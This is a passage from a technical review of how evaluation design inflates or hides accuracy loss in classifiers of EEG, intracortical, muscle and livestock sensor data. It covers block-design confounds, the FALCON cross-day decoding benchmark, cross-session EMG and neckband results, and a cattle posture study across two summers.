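Arbitrary labels provide the most direct test of whether a classifier can score well by recognising when the data were recorded. Li and colleagues showed pictures in random order, gave all 50 pictures in a block the same label regardless of what they showed, and trained classifiers to predict it. A support vector machine classified every test observation correctly. After they filtered out slow fluctuations in the data, the best classifier still scored 48 per cent.

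Another analysis in the early version supports the same conclusion. The original program was 93 per cent accurate even when it received a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment after the picture appeared. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one sample from an unknown point in the response should contain little information about the picture, but it can reflect the general voltage level during the block.

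The test on a new person is weaker evidence than it looks, because EEG differs so much between people that a classifier could fail even if it had learned to recognise brain responses to the pictures. Li and colleagues wanted to test on blocks that were absent from the training set, but each person had seen each class in only one block, so they had to hold out whole people.

In the new recordings, one participant went through the whole block experiment three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Li and colleagues trained on one run and tested on another. When the two runs had the same order, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance unless they filtered the data. When the orders differed, accuracy fell to chance even without the filter. A class's position in the session therefore affected the data in a way the classifier could use, perhaps because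 people tire and electrodes dry out in a similar way each time. But this test involved only one person.

#### The reply from the original team

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, agreed that slow drift had inflated the 82.9 per cent score, because they had accidentally analysed unfiltered data. After filtering, the original network scored 21.8 per cent and a newer one 48.8 per cent, using only fluctuations between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They think activity this fast is unlikely to reveal which block it was recorded in.

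However, a filter that removes slow changes in voltage does not remove slow changes in the strength of fast activity. In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) give the example of participants who start to squint when their eyes get tired, which adds high-frequency signals from the facial muscles.

Palazzo and colleagues also applied their trained classifiers to EEG recorded during the blank screens between blocks. They argued that classifiers relying on the time of recording should assign this EEG to the class shown just before or just after it. This happened 3.8 to 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The result counts against a strong, steady drift. But looking at a black screen produces different EEG from looking at photographs, and this difference could cause misclassifications even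 if the classifiers did rely on the time of recording.

Palazzo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures in random order. Their classifiers were also at chance with the true labels. With arbitrary block labels, they reached at most 11.4 per cent. The paper gives chance as 2.5 per cent, but it was probably 5 per cent, because 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50 make 20 blocks. The table shows both teams' results with similar filters, which kept frequencies between about 14 and 70 cycles per second.

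| Team and method | One class per block, true labels | Random order, arbitrary block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one classifier per person | 53% | 53% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, same type of classifier | 34% | 20% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, newer network, all six people together | 41% | 16% |

Recognising the block can account for the entire score in Li and colleagues' data, but accounts for a smaller part in Palazzo and colleagues' data. Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Li's long sessions, which lasted 23 minutes without a break and may have left participants too bored to process the pictures. They compare these with sessions of "about 4 minutes" in the original study, but that figure leaves out the blank screens. With blank screens included, as they are in the 23 minutes, the original sessions lasted almost six minutes. The breaks between the four original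 sessions may also have helped a classifier, since recognising the session narrows 40 classes to ten.

Palazzo and colleagues also argue that training on all six people together reduces the problem, because drift differs from person to person, but their own data give reason to doubt this. When they added a strong time pattern to the recordings, the newer network predicted arbitrary block labels with 52 per cent accuracy when trained on one person at a time and 72 per cent when trained on everyone. They also cite work that identifies people from their EEG with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, so a network could learn to recognise first the person and then the block.

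The two teams agree that drift inflated the original score, and both found chance performance when the pictures came in random order. Palazzo and colleagues explain the chance performance by arguing that responses to pictures that change every half second overlap, and that a viewer who sees 50 dogs in a row is more likely to think "dog" than one who sees a single dog among other things. They may be right, but the 48.8 per cent then comes entirely from recordings with one block per class, which can't show how much of the score comes from the pictures. To find out, a laboratory would have to show each class in several blocks, in a different order each time, and test the classifier on blocks left out of training.

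Li and colleagues also looked for this problem in 122 other papers that classified EEG recordings. About a third seemed free of it, another third seemed to have it, and the rest gave too little detail to judge. In about a dozen cases, the original researchers had designed their experiment carefully, but later users of the shared data introduced the leakage.

### Holding out blocks and trials

A passive brain–computer interface estimates a state such as mental workload from brain signals, without the user trying to control anything. Schroeder and colleagues used three EEG datasets with 74 participants to measure how much the choice of split affects such estimates. In all three, participants watched a stream of letters or numbers and indicated when one matched the item a set number of steps earlier. More steps mean a higher workload.

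The strictest test trained classifiers on the first block of each condition and tested them on later blocks. The loosest shuffled all the two-second samples before splitting them into training and test sets. Splits that ignored the blocks raised accuracy. The upper ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the increase were 12.7 percentage points for simple classifiers that compare patterns of correlation between electrodes, and 30.4 points for one that tunes many filters to the training data. The looser splits also leave more data for training, but this probably explains little of the increase, because training on two blocks instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy.

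Cutting the recordings into ten consecutive pieces inflated the scores about as much as shuffling them. Few samples in a consecutive piece have an immediate neighbour in the training set, so most of the inflation probably came from recognising the block rather than from near-copies. The choice of split also changed which classifier looked best. For the two most similar levels of workload, one of the simple classifiers scored highest in the strictest test, but the heavily tuned one scored highest when the split ignored the blocks.

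Keeping blocks intact when splitting the data was not enough in one of the datasets, in which participants did all three runs of a condition back to back on each of three days. Even with the stricter splits, scores from a single day were on average 10.1 per cent higher than scores from all three days. A held-out run still came just before or after training runs of the same condition, so the classifier could recognise that part of the day. Some of the difference must be the usual drop in scores on a new day, since the three-day test also required the classifiers to work across days.

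Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*. They used EEG to determine which of four directions a listener was attending to while several people spoke. In earlier recordings, the target stayed in the same direction for ten trials in a row. The new experiment used the same speech and the same kind of room but put the 40 trials in random order. In both cases, the researchers held out whole trials, so no test sample came from the same trial as a training sample.

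| Method (one-second samples, scalp electrodes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention network, directions in blocks | 92.3% |
| Same network, directions in random order | 29.1% |
| Simpler network, directions in random order | 29.4% |
| Simpler network, predicting the quarter of the session | 64.1% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. For the last row, Yan and colleagues gave the first ten trials of the randomly ordered session one label, the next ten another, and so on. The network could tell these quarters apart fairly well on trials it had never seen, because it had trained on other trials from the same quarters. But the 64 per cent doesn't fully account for the 92 per cent. The block recordings came from different participants, and Yan and colleagues found signs that listeners' brains respond more consistently when the target stays in one place.

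Poor attention is unlikely to explain the low scores in the random order. Yan and colleagues also used an older method, which reconstructs the rise and fall in loudness of the attended speech from the EEG and checks which of the four voices the reconstruction matches best. This method worked with both designs, with no significant difference in performance, so the listeners in the new experiment were following the right voice. Knowing the time of recording doesn't help the older method, because it has to match a particular stretch of speech.

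White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, found that block-respecting splits also sometimes gave scores below the true accuracy. One likely reason is that the classifier still learns features specific to the training blocks and relies on them in test blocks, where they cause errors. With a confounded dataset, a better split may therefore remove the falsely high score without showing how well a classifier trained on better data would perform.

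### Mixing the classes within every session

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording every class in every session, in an order that varies. Recognising the day then does not help the classifier predict the label, because each day contains all the classes in similar proportions. Near-copies within a session remain a problem, so researchers still have to keep whole sessions together when splitting the data.

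Dennler and colleagues recommend randomising the order of gases and of every other setting that varies, such as wind speed. They also advise measuring a reference gas at short intervals to track the drift. If a task requires blocks, Schroeder and colleagues suggest many short ones instead of a few long ones. The order should differ between sessions, because Li and colleagues found in their participant that a fixed order can reveal the class even on a separate run.

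Mixing the order causes problems because gas sensors need time to recover before the next gas, and brain responses to rapidly changing pictures overlap. Palazzo and colleagues recommend showing a blank screen of random length between pictures, long enough for the response to die down. This makes the experiment longer, but it deals with their main objection to a random order.

The reason a split can't replace mixing is easiest to see with one feature. Let μ_A and μ_B be the true means of the two classes, and b₁ and b₂ the offsets on days 1 and 2. If the laboratory records only class A on day 1 and only class B on day 2, the average difference between the two sets of recordings is

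(μ_B − μ_A) + (b₂ − b₁).

If class A is recorded on one day and class B on another, the measured difference between them is the sum of the class difference, μ_B − μ_A, and the offset between days. No analysis of these data alone can separate the two. If both classes are recorded on both days, the offset is the same for A and B within each day, so subtracting A's mean from B's within a day removes it and leaves μ_B − μ_A.

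A grouped split can't help when each class was recorded on only one day. If the researcher holds out day 1, the only day with class A recordings, the training set contains no examples of class A, and the classifier gets every observation from that day wrong. If the researcher holds out animals instead, and all the animals had their class A recordings on day 1, features specific to that day appear in both the training and test data, so the score is still inflated.

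Recording each class on several days makes a grouped split possible, provided the days are in random order. With k days per class and day offsets with standard deviation σ, the unwanted part of the average difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). In the worked example, where the true difference between the classes is 2 and σ is 1, this is 1.4 with one day per class and 0.45 with ten. The order matters because a steadily drifting sensor can still separate the classes if a laboratory records class A throughout January and class B throughout February, even though each class has many days. Holding out a day in mid-January does not solve this, since the days on either side of it are in the training set with the same label. A laboratory that discovers the problem after it has finished recording has to record some of the classes again, on days when it also records the others.

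## How much accuracy is lost on a new day when the subject stays the same?

On a new recording day, a classifier can lose two percentage points of accuracy or most of its advantage over guessing, even if the subject, task and equipment stay the same. Most teams measure this loss on their own recordings and split the data in their own way, so their figures are hard to compare. Researchers who work on implanted brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into text or device movements for people with paralysis, now have a common test.

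### FALCON and its hidden test days

In 2024, Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, in *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark*, released five sets of recordings from electrodes inside the brain:

- M1: a monkey reaches for one of four objects in one of eight places and handles it. The decoder predicts the activity of 16 muscles in the arm and hand.
- M2: a monkey moves its fingers to control a virtual hand. The decoder predicts two finger velocities.
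- H1: a person attempts to reach and grasp on cue. The decoder predicts seven velocities for a robotic arm and hand.
- H2: a person copies sentences by attempting to write each letter. The decoder predicts the characters.
- B1: a zebra finch sings. The decoder predicts the spectrogram of the song, meaning the strength of each sound frequency over time.

Only the handwriting task is classification. The other four are regression tasks, in which the decoder predicts continuous quantities. The score is R² for the three movement tasks, the word error rate for handwriting and the mean squared error for birdsong. A loss in R² can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

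Developers may train on the earlier sessions of each dataset, which are called "held-in"; the later ones are "held-out". *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that M2's 13 sessions took place on eight days within a 36-day period. The first four days are held-in and the last four held-out, and three of the held-out days came three to four weeks after the last held-in day. Developers receive the first 60 per cent of every held-in session, about 39 minutes in total, but only the first 10 per cent of every held-out session. The organisers keep the last 40 per cent of each session on their server for evaluation. *SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports four held-in and three held-out days for M1, and six held-in and seven held-out days for H1.

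Teams upload a program instead of a list of predictions. For the movement tasks, the server feeds the program the hidden recording step by step, so it can't look ahead. The program isn't given the true movements or told where each trial begins. Karpowicz and colleagues found that a network trained on recordings cut into trials did worse on the continuous stream.

FALCON accepts entries that use different amounts of data from the new day. A zero-shot entry uses none and doesn't change. A few-shot entry uses the short calibration recording, either with the true movements (supervised) or with the neural activity alone (unsupervised). A test-time-adaptive entry needs no calibration recording. It updates itself during the test, usually by treating its own corrected predictions as labels.

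### The same-day reference

A decoder may score badly on a new day because it failed to transfer or because that day's recording contains too little information for any decoder to do well. To tell these apart, Karpowicz and colleagues trained a reference decoder, which they call an oracle, for each held-out day. They trained it on the calibration recording and a part of the session that developers never see, then tested it on the same evaluation data as the other entries.

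The table gives results for monkey reach and grasp (M1) and for handwriting (H2). The linear decoder adds up recent spike counts with fixed weights. The recurrent neural network keeps a memory of earlier time steps. Both learned from a single session, while the transformer, a network that weighs all parts of its input against each other, learned from several.

| Task and decoder | Measure | New day, unchanged | Adapted to the new day | Same-day reference |
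|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp, linear decoder | R² | 0.34 | – | 0.53 |
| Reach and grasp, recurrent network | R² | −0.60 | – | 0.75 |
| Reach and grasp, multi-session transformer | R² | – | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Handwriting, network with language model | Word error rate | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The same-day reference separates loss due to data that were harder to decode from loss due to failed transfer. Linear decoders trained and tested on the same day averaged 0.54 on the held-in days and 0.53 on the held-out days, so the later recordings were about as informative as the earlier ones. Nearly all of the drop to 0.34 therefore came from failed transfer. For the human reach-and-grasp task, the recurrent network's same-day score fell from 0.51 on the earlier days to 0.44 on the later ones, and its score without retraining was 0.09. About 0.07 of the loss came from harder data and 0.35 from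 failed transfer. In birdsong, the same-day model's error rose by a third on the later days, while the unchanged model's error roughly quadrupled.

An R² of −0.60 means that the squared errors were 60 per cent larger than if the decoder had always guessed the mean. The recurrent network was much better than the linear decoder on the day it was trained and much worse on a new day, so a laboratory that chose by same-day scores would have picked the wrong decoder to use unchanged on a new day. One likely reason for the reversal is that a flexible network can learn more of the detail specific to one session.

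The recurrent network did much worse on some new days than on others. It averaged 0.52 over the four held-in days, only one of which was its training day. If it scored a typical 0.75 on that day, it averaged about 0.44 on the other three, compared with −0.60 on the later days. This suggests that the loss grew with time, unlike the bounded drift that Bishop and colleagues found. The gap between the held-in and later days is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karpowicz and colleagues chose this network for its good performance on the other held-in days.

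For handwriting, the language model corrects the network's letters to form likely words. Without it, the word error rate was 0.15 for the reference and 0.53 for the unchanged network. The language model removed four fifths of the reference's errors but less than a third of the unchanged network's, probably because it relies on most of the letters being correct. The adapted entry, a test-time adaptation method called CORP, recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy without a calibration recording, but it still made almost four times as many errors as the reference.

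#### What a reference can and can't establish

The adapted transformer scored 0.59 after learning from only a short calibration recording from the new day, while its same-day reference scored 0.78 after learning from more of that day's data. The gap of 0.19 is therefore the loss from having only a short calibration, and the loss with no calibration is probably larger. The "same-day" references for the transformer and for handwriting also learned from other days.

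A low reference score can come from a weak decoder as well as a poor recording. On the finger task, the linear reference reached only 0.26, but the transformer reached 0.58 on the same days, so the signals contained information that the linear decoder was too simple to extract. A reference should therefore be at least as capable as the decoder under test.

A low score on a new day is hard to interpret without a reference model trained on most of that day's data. For two other monkeys, *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding* reports R² values of 0.01 and −0.14 for an unchanged recurrent network on new days. After training on 32 labelled trials from the new day, the same network reached 0.77 and 0.70, so the recordings still contained the information it needed. The unchanged network had failed because the laboratory sorted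 the spikes into neurons afresh for every session, so the same input could come from a different neuron each time. But on one of the later days every method did worse, including the retrained network, which fell to 0.48. A reference model could show whether the signals were worse that day or 32 trials were too few.

Signals from the same person can be harder to decode on some days than on others, even within a couple of weeks. Lyu and colleagues decoded attempted speech from a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They fine-tuned a network on data from five later days in August 2022. It got 27 per cent of phonemes wrong on each of the first two days and 35 to 37 per cent on the last three, even though it had seen data from all five. A fixed decoder that did 8 points worse on the last three days might therefore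 have transferred to them just as well as to the first two.

### FALCON scores in 2025 and 2026

The Systems Neural Engineering Lab, which leads the project, says the leaderboard has no closing date. Newer methods have narrowed the gap to the reference. The finger task (M2) has the most complete record. The table compares the best original scores with those of the best single models that Lyu and colleagues list in October 2026.

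| Data used from the new day | Best R² in 2024 | Best R² in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Neural activity only | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Neural activity and true movements | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 60% of each session (reference) | 0.58 | – |

All three 2026 scores come from NeuroLens, Lyu and colleagues' network, although an unpublished entry called PAR also reached 0.53. Between these dates, Le and colleagues scored 0.26 using only neural activity. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. With labelled calibration data, it reached 0.48, only 0.05 more than its 2024 predecessor.

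Zero-shot decoding of finger movements remains poor. An R² of 0.16 is only slightly better than guessing the mean, and the standard deviation across the four held-out days is also 0.16, so the decoder was probably little better than that guess on some days.

The 0.44 score depends partly on labels. NeuroLens adjusts to a new day using neural activity alone, but Lyu and colleagues list R² on the held-out days' calibration data as their criterion for choosing which saved version of the network to use, and calculating R² requires the true finger movements. A user without labels could not choose this way and might get a somewhat lower score. The zero-shot result doesn't have this problem, because the team chose the version for it using held-in data.

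An unpublished entry that combines several networks scored 0.60 after a labelled calibration, slightly more than the reference. This comparison probably understates the accuracy lost on a new day, because the reference is a single model from 2024 and the combined networks would presumably score higher if they could train on 60 per cent of each new session.

On the other movement tasks, the newer methods have not reached the transformer's reference scores. For reach and grasp, Le and colleagues scored 0.66 without labels, compared with 0.59 for the 2024 transformer with labels and a reference of 0.78. For the human arm task, their method scored 0.29, and the association-profile method, which uses a few labelled trials but leaves the network's weights unchanged, scored 0.44. Both scores are below the 2024 transformer's 0.52 after labelled calibration and its reference of 0.63.

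These scores all come from stored recordings of one subject per task over a few days, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

### Muscle signals after the electrodes come off

Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, measured how much worse a classifier recognises hand gestures after the electrodes are taken off and put back on. They used DB6, a public dataset in which ten people performed seven grasps while 16 electrodes in two rings recorded forearm muscle activity. Each person completed two sessions on different days. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the repetitions from the first session and tested it on the remaining fifth and on the whole second session.

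A neural encoder with about 3.3 million parameters and a linear classifier fitted separately to each person both scored lower in a new session. Every classifier labelled 300-millisecond windows, and a vote across the windows in one repetition of a gesture decided the final label. After this vote, the encoder's macro-F1 fell from 0.978 within the session to 0.688 in the new one, and the linear classifier's fell from 0.861 to 0.540.

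Odeyemi and Zhang conclude that the encoder lost less than the linear classifier to the change of day, 0.290 against 0.321 with voting. On single windows, without voting, the encoder lost more, with accuracy falling by 30 percentage points against 19 for the linear classifier. Voting raises the encoder's within-session score almost to the maximum, which limits how large its measured loss can be. The encoder was clearly the better choice for a new day on both measures, but whether it was more robust depends on the measure.

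A person's score within a session did not reliably predict their score on a new day. The encoder's macro-F1 was between 0.94 and 1.00 within the session for all ten people, but ranged from 0.45 to 0.91 in the new session. For the three people with perfect scores in the first session, it fell to 0.87, 0.78 and 0.56.

Odeyemi and Zhang also tried to recover the loss without labels. Their most reliable method shifts and rescales the encoder's features so that the means and variances match those of the first session. It improved the score for all ten people, but raised the average only from 0.688 to 0.717, recovering a tenth of the loss. Training on one labelled repetition of each gesture helped about as much. Repeated runs of the unadapted encoder gave average scores between 0.676 and 0.710, so the gain is about as large as the difference between runs. It is still probably real, because the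 researchers compared each adapted encoder with the same encoder before adaptation, and the score rose for every person.

Other studies report scores above 80 per cent for new sessions in DB6. Odeyemi and Zhang attribute the difference to how those studies evaluated their classifiers. Some used data from the new session, counted rest as a class or tested only on the steady middle part of a grasp. Two earlier networks that used no data from the new session labelled 50 and 51 per cent of windows correctly, compared with 55 per cent for the encoder.

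#### Eight commands and a neckband

Spacone, Frey and colleagues (2026) built *SilentWear*, a fabric neckband with dry electrodes that recognises eight spoken or silently mouthed commands, such as "left" and "stop". Four people each did three sessions on different days, and the researchers repositioned the neckband between sessions. Each session had five batches of spoken commands and five of silent ones, with 20 repetitions of every command per batch.

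In the pooled test, the classifier trained on four batches from each session and was tested on the fifth. In the new-session test, it trained on two whole sessions and was tested on the third. Both tests eventually covered every batch and used similar amounts of training data (twelve and ten batches), so the difference between their scores is a fairly clean estimate of the accuracy lost when the classifier has no training data from the test day.

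Average accuracy fell from 84.8 to 71.1 per cent for spoken commands and from 77.5 to 59.3 per cent for silent ones. These averages include rest as a ninth class, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly even in a new session. If it always recognised rest correctly in both tests, accuracy on the eight commands alone fell by 15 points for spoken commands and 20 for silent ones, instead of 14 and 18.

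One session greatly lowered the average. The second participant's accuracy for spoken commands fell from 83 to 59 per cent, mainly because of errors in the first session, when the signals had a different size and shape. Spacone and colleagues suspect that the neckband was loose or in a different place. The other three people lost between 8 and 13 points. Loose bands are normal in daily use, so leaving this session out would make the result too optimistic, but twelve sessions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

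A short recalibration helped much more here than in DB6. After about ten minutes of new recordings, with 20 repetitions of each command, accuracy rose from 70 to 80 per cent for spoken commands and from 58 to 72 per cent for silent ones. These gains closed roughly two thirds of the gap to the pooled scores.

### An EEG study with almost no loss

*A Dual-Validation Framework for Temporal Robustness Assessment in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) reports a much smaller loss for motor imagery, in which people imagine a movement and a classifier identifies it from the EEG. Six volunteers imagined clenching the left or right hand, or bending the left or right foot. Separate classifiers distinguished left from right for the hands and for the feet. Average accuracy across ten types of classifier fell from 80.9 to 78.9 per cent. The preprint reports this drop of 2.0 percentage points as a 2.5 per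 cent loss, which is relative to the initial accuracy.

The sessions were only one or two days apart, and the volunteers did the same tasks with the same 16-channel equipment and electrode layout, so probably little changed except the exact fit of the electrodes and the volunteers' state. The features measure how the signal's power is divided among several combinations of electrodes, so they are also unaffected by one common kind of shift, in which all the signals become stronger or weaker by the same proportion.

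The two tests used different amounts of training data. Each session had 20 trials for the hands and 20 for the feet. The within-session test split each set of 20 into five parts, training the classifier on 16 trials and testing it on four. The cross-session test trained on all 20 trials per set from one session and tested on all 20 from another. With so few examples, four more per set can noticeably improve accuracy, which would hide part of the loss in a new session. This may be why the two weakest types of classifier did slightly better in a new session than in their own, by 1.1 and 1.8 points. Training on 16 trials per set in both tests would have made the comparison fairer.

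The results are also imprecise, with standard deviations of 12 to 25 points for the individual classifiers. The preprint reports a statistically significant difference between the two tests (p = 0.010) using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the sizes and directions of paired differences. Applying this test to the average losses of the ten types of classifier gives the same p-value. The analysis therefore seems to have treated the classifiers as independent observations, although all ten used the same recordings from six people. The p-value is weak evidence that another six people would show a similar loss.

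#### Does a low starting accuracy leave less to lose?

A classifier that starts near chance can't lose much accuracy. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so the average EEG classifier had 31 points to lose. The neckband classifier had 74 points to lose for spoken commands. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the advantage over guessing remains:

share kept = (accuracy in the new session − chance) / (accuracy in the same session − chance).

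For the neckband, "same session" means the pooled test. The chance level for DB6 assumes that its eight classes, including rest, are equally common.

| Classifier | Same session | New session | Chance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB6, encoder, single windows | 84.7% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 59% |
| DB6, linear classifier, single windows | 63.0% | 43.7% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Neckband, neural network, spoken | 84.8% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 81% |
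| Neckband, random forest, spoken | 69.4% | 58.5% | 11.1% | 81% |
| Neckband, neural network, silent | 77.5% | 59.3% | 11.1% | 73% |
| Motor imagery, average of ten types | 80.9% | 78.9% | 50.0% | 94% |

The neckband results for spoken commands fit the idea well. The random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, lost 11 points and the neural network lost 14, but both kept 81 per cent of their advantage. The random forest lost fewer points only because its advantage was smaller to begin with. By the same measure, the fixed classifiers of Bishop and colleagues kept 78 and 73 per cent of the advantage that daily retraining gave.

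The association-profile paper makes a similar point about FALCON, where the linear decoder has small gaps between held-in and held-out days because its held-in scores are already low. R² needs no correction for chance. The linear decoder's R² fell about 0.2 below the reference on both monkey tasks, which left 64 per cent of the reference's R² for reach and grasp but only 23 per cent for finger movements. A low starting score doesn't limit the loss, however, because R² can fall below zero, as the recurrent network's did.

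The low starting point explains only part of the small loss in motor imagery. If the EEG classifiers had kept 81 per cent of their advantage, as the neckband classifiers did for spoken commands, they would have lost about 6 points instead of 2. The worked example with two classes and one feature supports the same conclusion. In that example, a classifier that starts at 81 per cent accuracy loses about 12 points when tested on a different day if the offset varies between days as much as observations vary within a class. The loss drops to 2 points only if the standard deviation of the offset is about 0.3 times the standard deviation within a class. The shift could have been small because the sessions were close together and the features were insensitive to overall signal strength. The unequal training sets probably also hid some of the loss.

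Other EEG results are less encouraging. The preprint cites a longitudinal study of a pilot who trained for a race at Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. The pilot steered by motor imagery and averaged 120 seconds in training but took 196 seconds in the official race. The preprint attributes the slower time to a change in the EEG features, although a competition also differs from training in other ways. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two people imagined writing letters, and the researchers tested their classifier on whole sessions left out of training. Accuracy was between 25 and 28 per cent in all five sessions and never significantly above chance, even though each session had 400 to 800 trials. This result shows a loss of accuracy between sessions only if the classifier can recognise the imagined letters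 within a session.

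## How much is lost on new animals, laboratories and protocols?

Classifiers lose little accuracy on new animals in some studies and most of it in others, and nobody has a good general estimate of the loss in a new laboratory. These changes rarely occur alone, since new animals are usually recorded on new days, and another laboratory has its own cages, cameras and annotators. Some published comparisons also compute the score differently across tests, or include data from the new setting in training.

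### Lying and standing in a herd of cattle

Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, tested one task in four ways. The task was to classify, for each minute, whether an animal in a beef herd in Brandenburg, Germany, was lying down or standing. In 2024, observers labelled 24,231 minutes from 106 animals on nine days between July and September. In 2025, they labelled 13,949 minutes from 95 animals on three days in August, and 43 of these animals were not in the 2024 data. "Standing" includes walking and feeding and makes up about 80 per cent of the minutes.

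Each animal wore a collar that counted movements above six acceleration thresholds and tracked the distance walked. All 43 new animals and 72 of the 2024 animals also had a bolus, a sensor that stays in the rumen (the first stomach compartment) and sends readings such as temperature and rumination every ten minutes. A weather station added readings every 15 minutes. To get one row of data per minute, the researchers repeated the latest bolus and weather readings until the next ones arrived.

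The main classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The four tests were:

- Random split: single minutes from 2024 go to training or test at random.
- Grouped split: a fifth of the 2024 animals form the test set, and one score covers all their minutes together. The result is the average of ten such splits.
- Leave-one-animal-out: each 2024 animal in turn is the test set. The result is the average of the animals' scores.
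- New year: the classifier trains on 2024 and is tested on the 43 new animals in 2025. The result is again the average of the animals' scores.

The table gives macro-F1, with the 2024 results limited to the 72 animals that had a bolus.

| Sensors | Random split | Grouped split | Leave-one-animal-out | New year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Collar and bolus | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
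| Collar and weather | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Keeping the test animals out of training lowered the score by only 0.01 with the collar alone, but by 0.05 with all sensors. Repeated bolus readings probably explain the difference. Up to ten successive minutes from one animal share the same bolus values, and an animal rarely changes posture within ten minutes. A random split therefore leaves near-copies of most test minutes in the training set, as it does with successive video frames. The collar data change every minute, so test minutes are harder to recognise from the training set.

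#### Pooled scores and scores per animal

The drop from 0.94 to 0.89 comes mainly from how the scores are averaged, not from a stricter test. Both tests keep the test animals out of training, and leave-one-animal-out even trains on more animals. When all minutes are counted together, an animal that lay down for five minutes has almost no influence on the F1 score for lying, but in an average over animals it counts as much as one that lay down for two hours.

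Uka and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.94 to 0.49, which compares a pooled score with an average over animals. Comparing 0.89 with 0.49 is fairer, because both are averages over animals, and it gives a loss of 0.40 instead of 0.45.

Even this comparison has a problem, because several animals only stood or only lay during the observations. Suppose an animal stands for all 150 minutes of its recording, and the classifier labels 149 of them as standing and one as lying. The F1 score is 0.997 for standing but 0 for lying, because the animal never lay down. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is therefore 0.50, although the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time. If it had also labelled the last minute correctly, common software would ignore lying and give a macro-F1 of 1.

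Animals with a single posture were probably more common in 2025, when observers labelled about two and a half hours per animal, compared with almost four in 2024. The published scores also point to a problem of this kind. Macro-F1 is the mean of the two classes' F1 scores, so its average over animals should equal the mean of the two class averages. They match in the leave-one-animal-out test, but not in the new-year test with all sensors. There, the class averages are 0.86 for standing and 0.41 for lying, a mean of 0.64, but the paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.49.

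The reported macro-F1 is 20 to 23 per cent below the mean of the class averages for all four sets of sensors. This may be because the class averages leave out animals that never showed a given posture, while macro-F1 counts the missing posture as zero. That would lower all four macro-F1 scores by a similar proportion if some animals only stood and others only lay.

| Measure | Collar, 2024 | Collar, 2025 | All sensors, 2024 | All sensors, 2025 |
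|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 as reported | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Mean of the two class averages | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With all sensors, the loss is 0.40 by the reported macro-F1, 0.25 by the mean of the class averages and 0.31 by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is probably the best measure, because common software calculates it only from the postures an animal showed. The classifier did much worse in 2025, but the macro-F1 of 0.49 understates its performance.

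Single-posture animals may also explain part of the spread between animals within 2024. In the leave-one-animal-out test, the F1 score for lying had a standard deviation of 0.27 across animals, and the classifier did little better than chance on a group of them. Uka and colleagues conclude that the classifier fails on some animals despite good averages. They are probably right, but a few mistakes can also give an animal that hardly ever lay down a very low F1 score for lying. The standard deviation of balanced accuracy was only 0.11.

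#### Was the second summer simply harder?

Leave-one-animal-out testing already uses unfamiliar animals, so the further loss in 2025 must have other causes, one of which is the change of year. The 43 new animals may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the result. For example, 81 per cent of them were of mixed breed, compared with 33 per cent of the 2024 animals. Uka and colleagues tested the old classifier only on these new animals. Testing it on the other 52 animals recorded in 2025, which were also in the 2024 data, would have shown the effect of a new year on familiar animals.

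The 2025 recordings may also have been harder for any classifier. To check, Uka and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on the 2025 recordings alone, leaving out one animal at a time. This is close to the comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend, but Uka and colleagues report no score for it. They mention only a "lower intrinsic separability" of the postures in 2025, which they attribute partly to minutes in which an animal was getting up or lying down. Some of the loss would therefore have occurred even with a classifier trained on 2025 data. The data and code are public, so other researchers could work out how much.

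All 43 animals also shared the same three days. The average over the animals describes them on those days fairly precisely, but it is a single example of what happens from one summer to the next.

#### Why the extra sensors stopped helping

Within 2024, adding the bolus and the weather station to the collar raised the score by 0.06 in the leave-one-animal-out test. In 2025 the collar alone did best, but its lead over the collar with weather data was only 0.01, far too small to be meaningful with 43 animals, so the weather data didn't help in the new year but did little harm. Adding the bolus to the collar did much more harm, lowering the F1 score for lying from 0.52 to 0.14 and balanced accuracy to 0.52, so the classifier hardly recognised lying.

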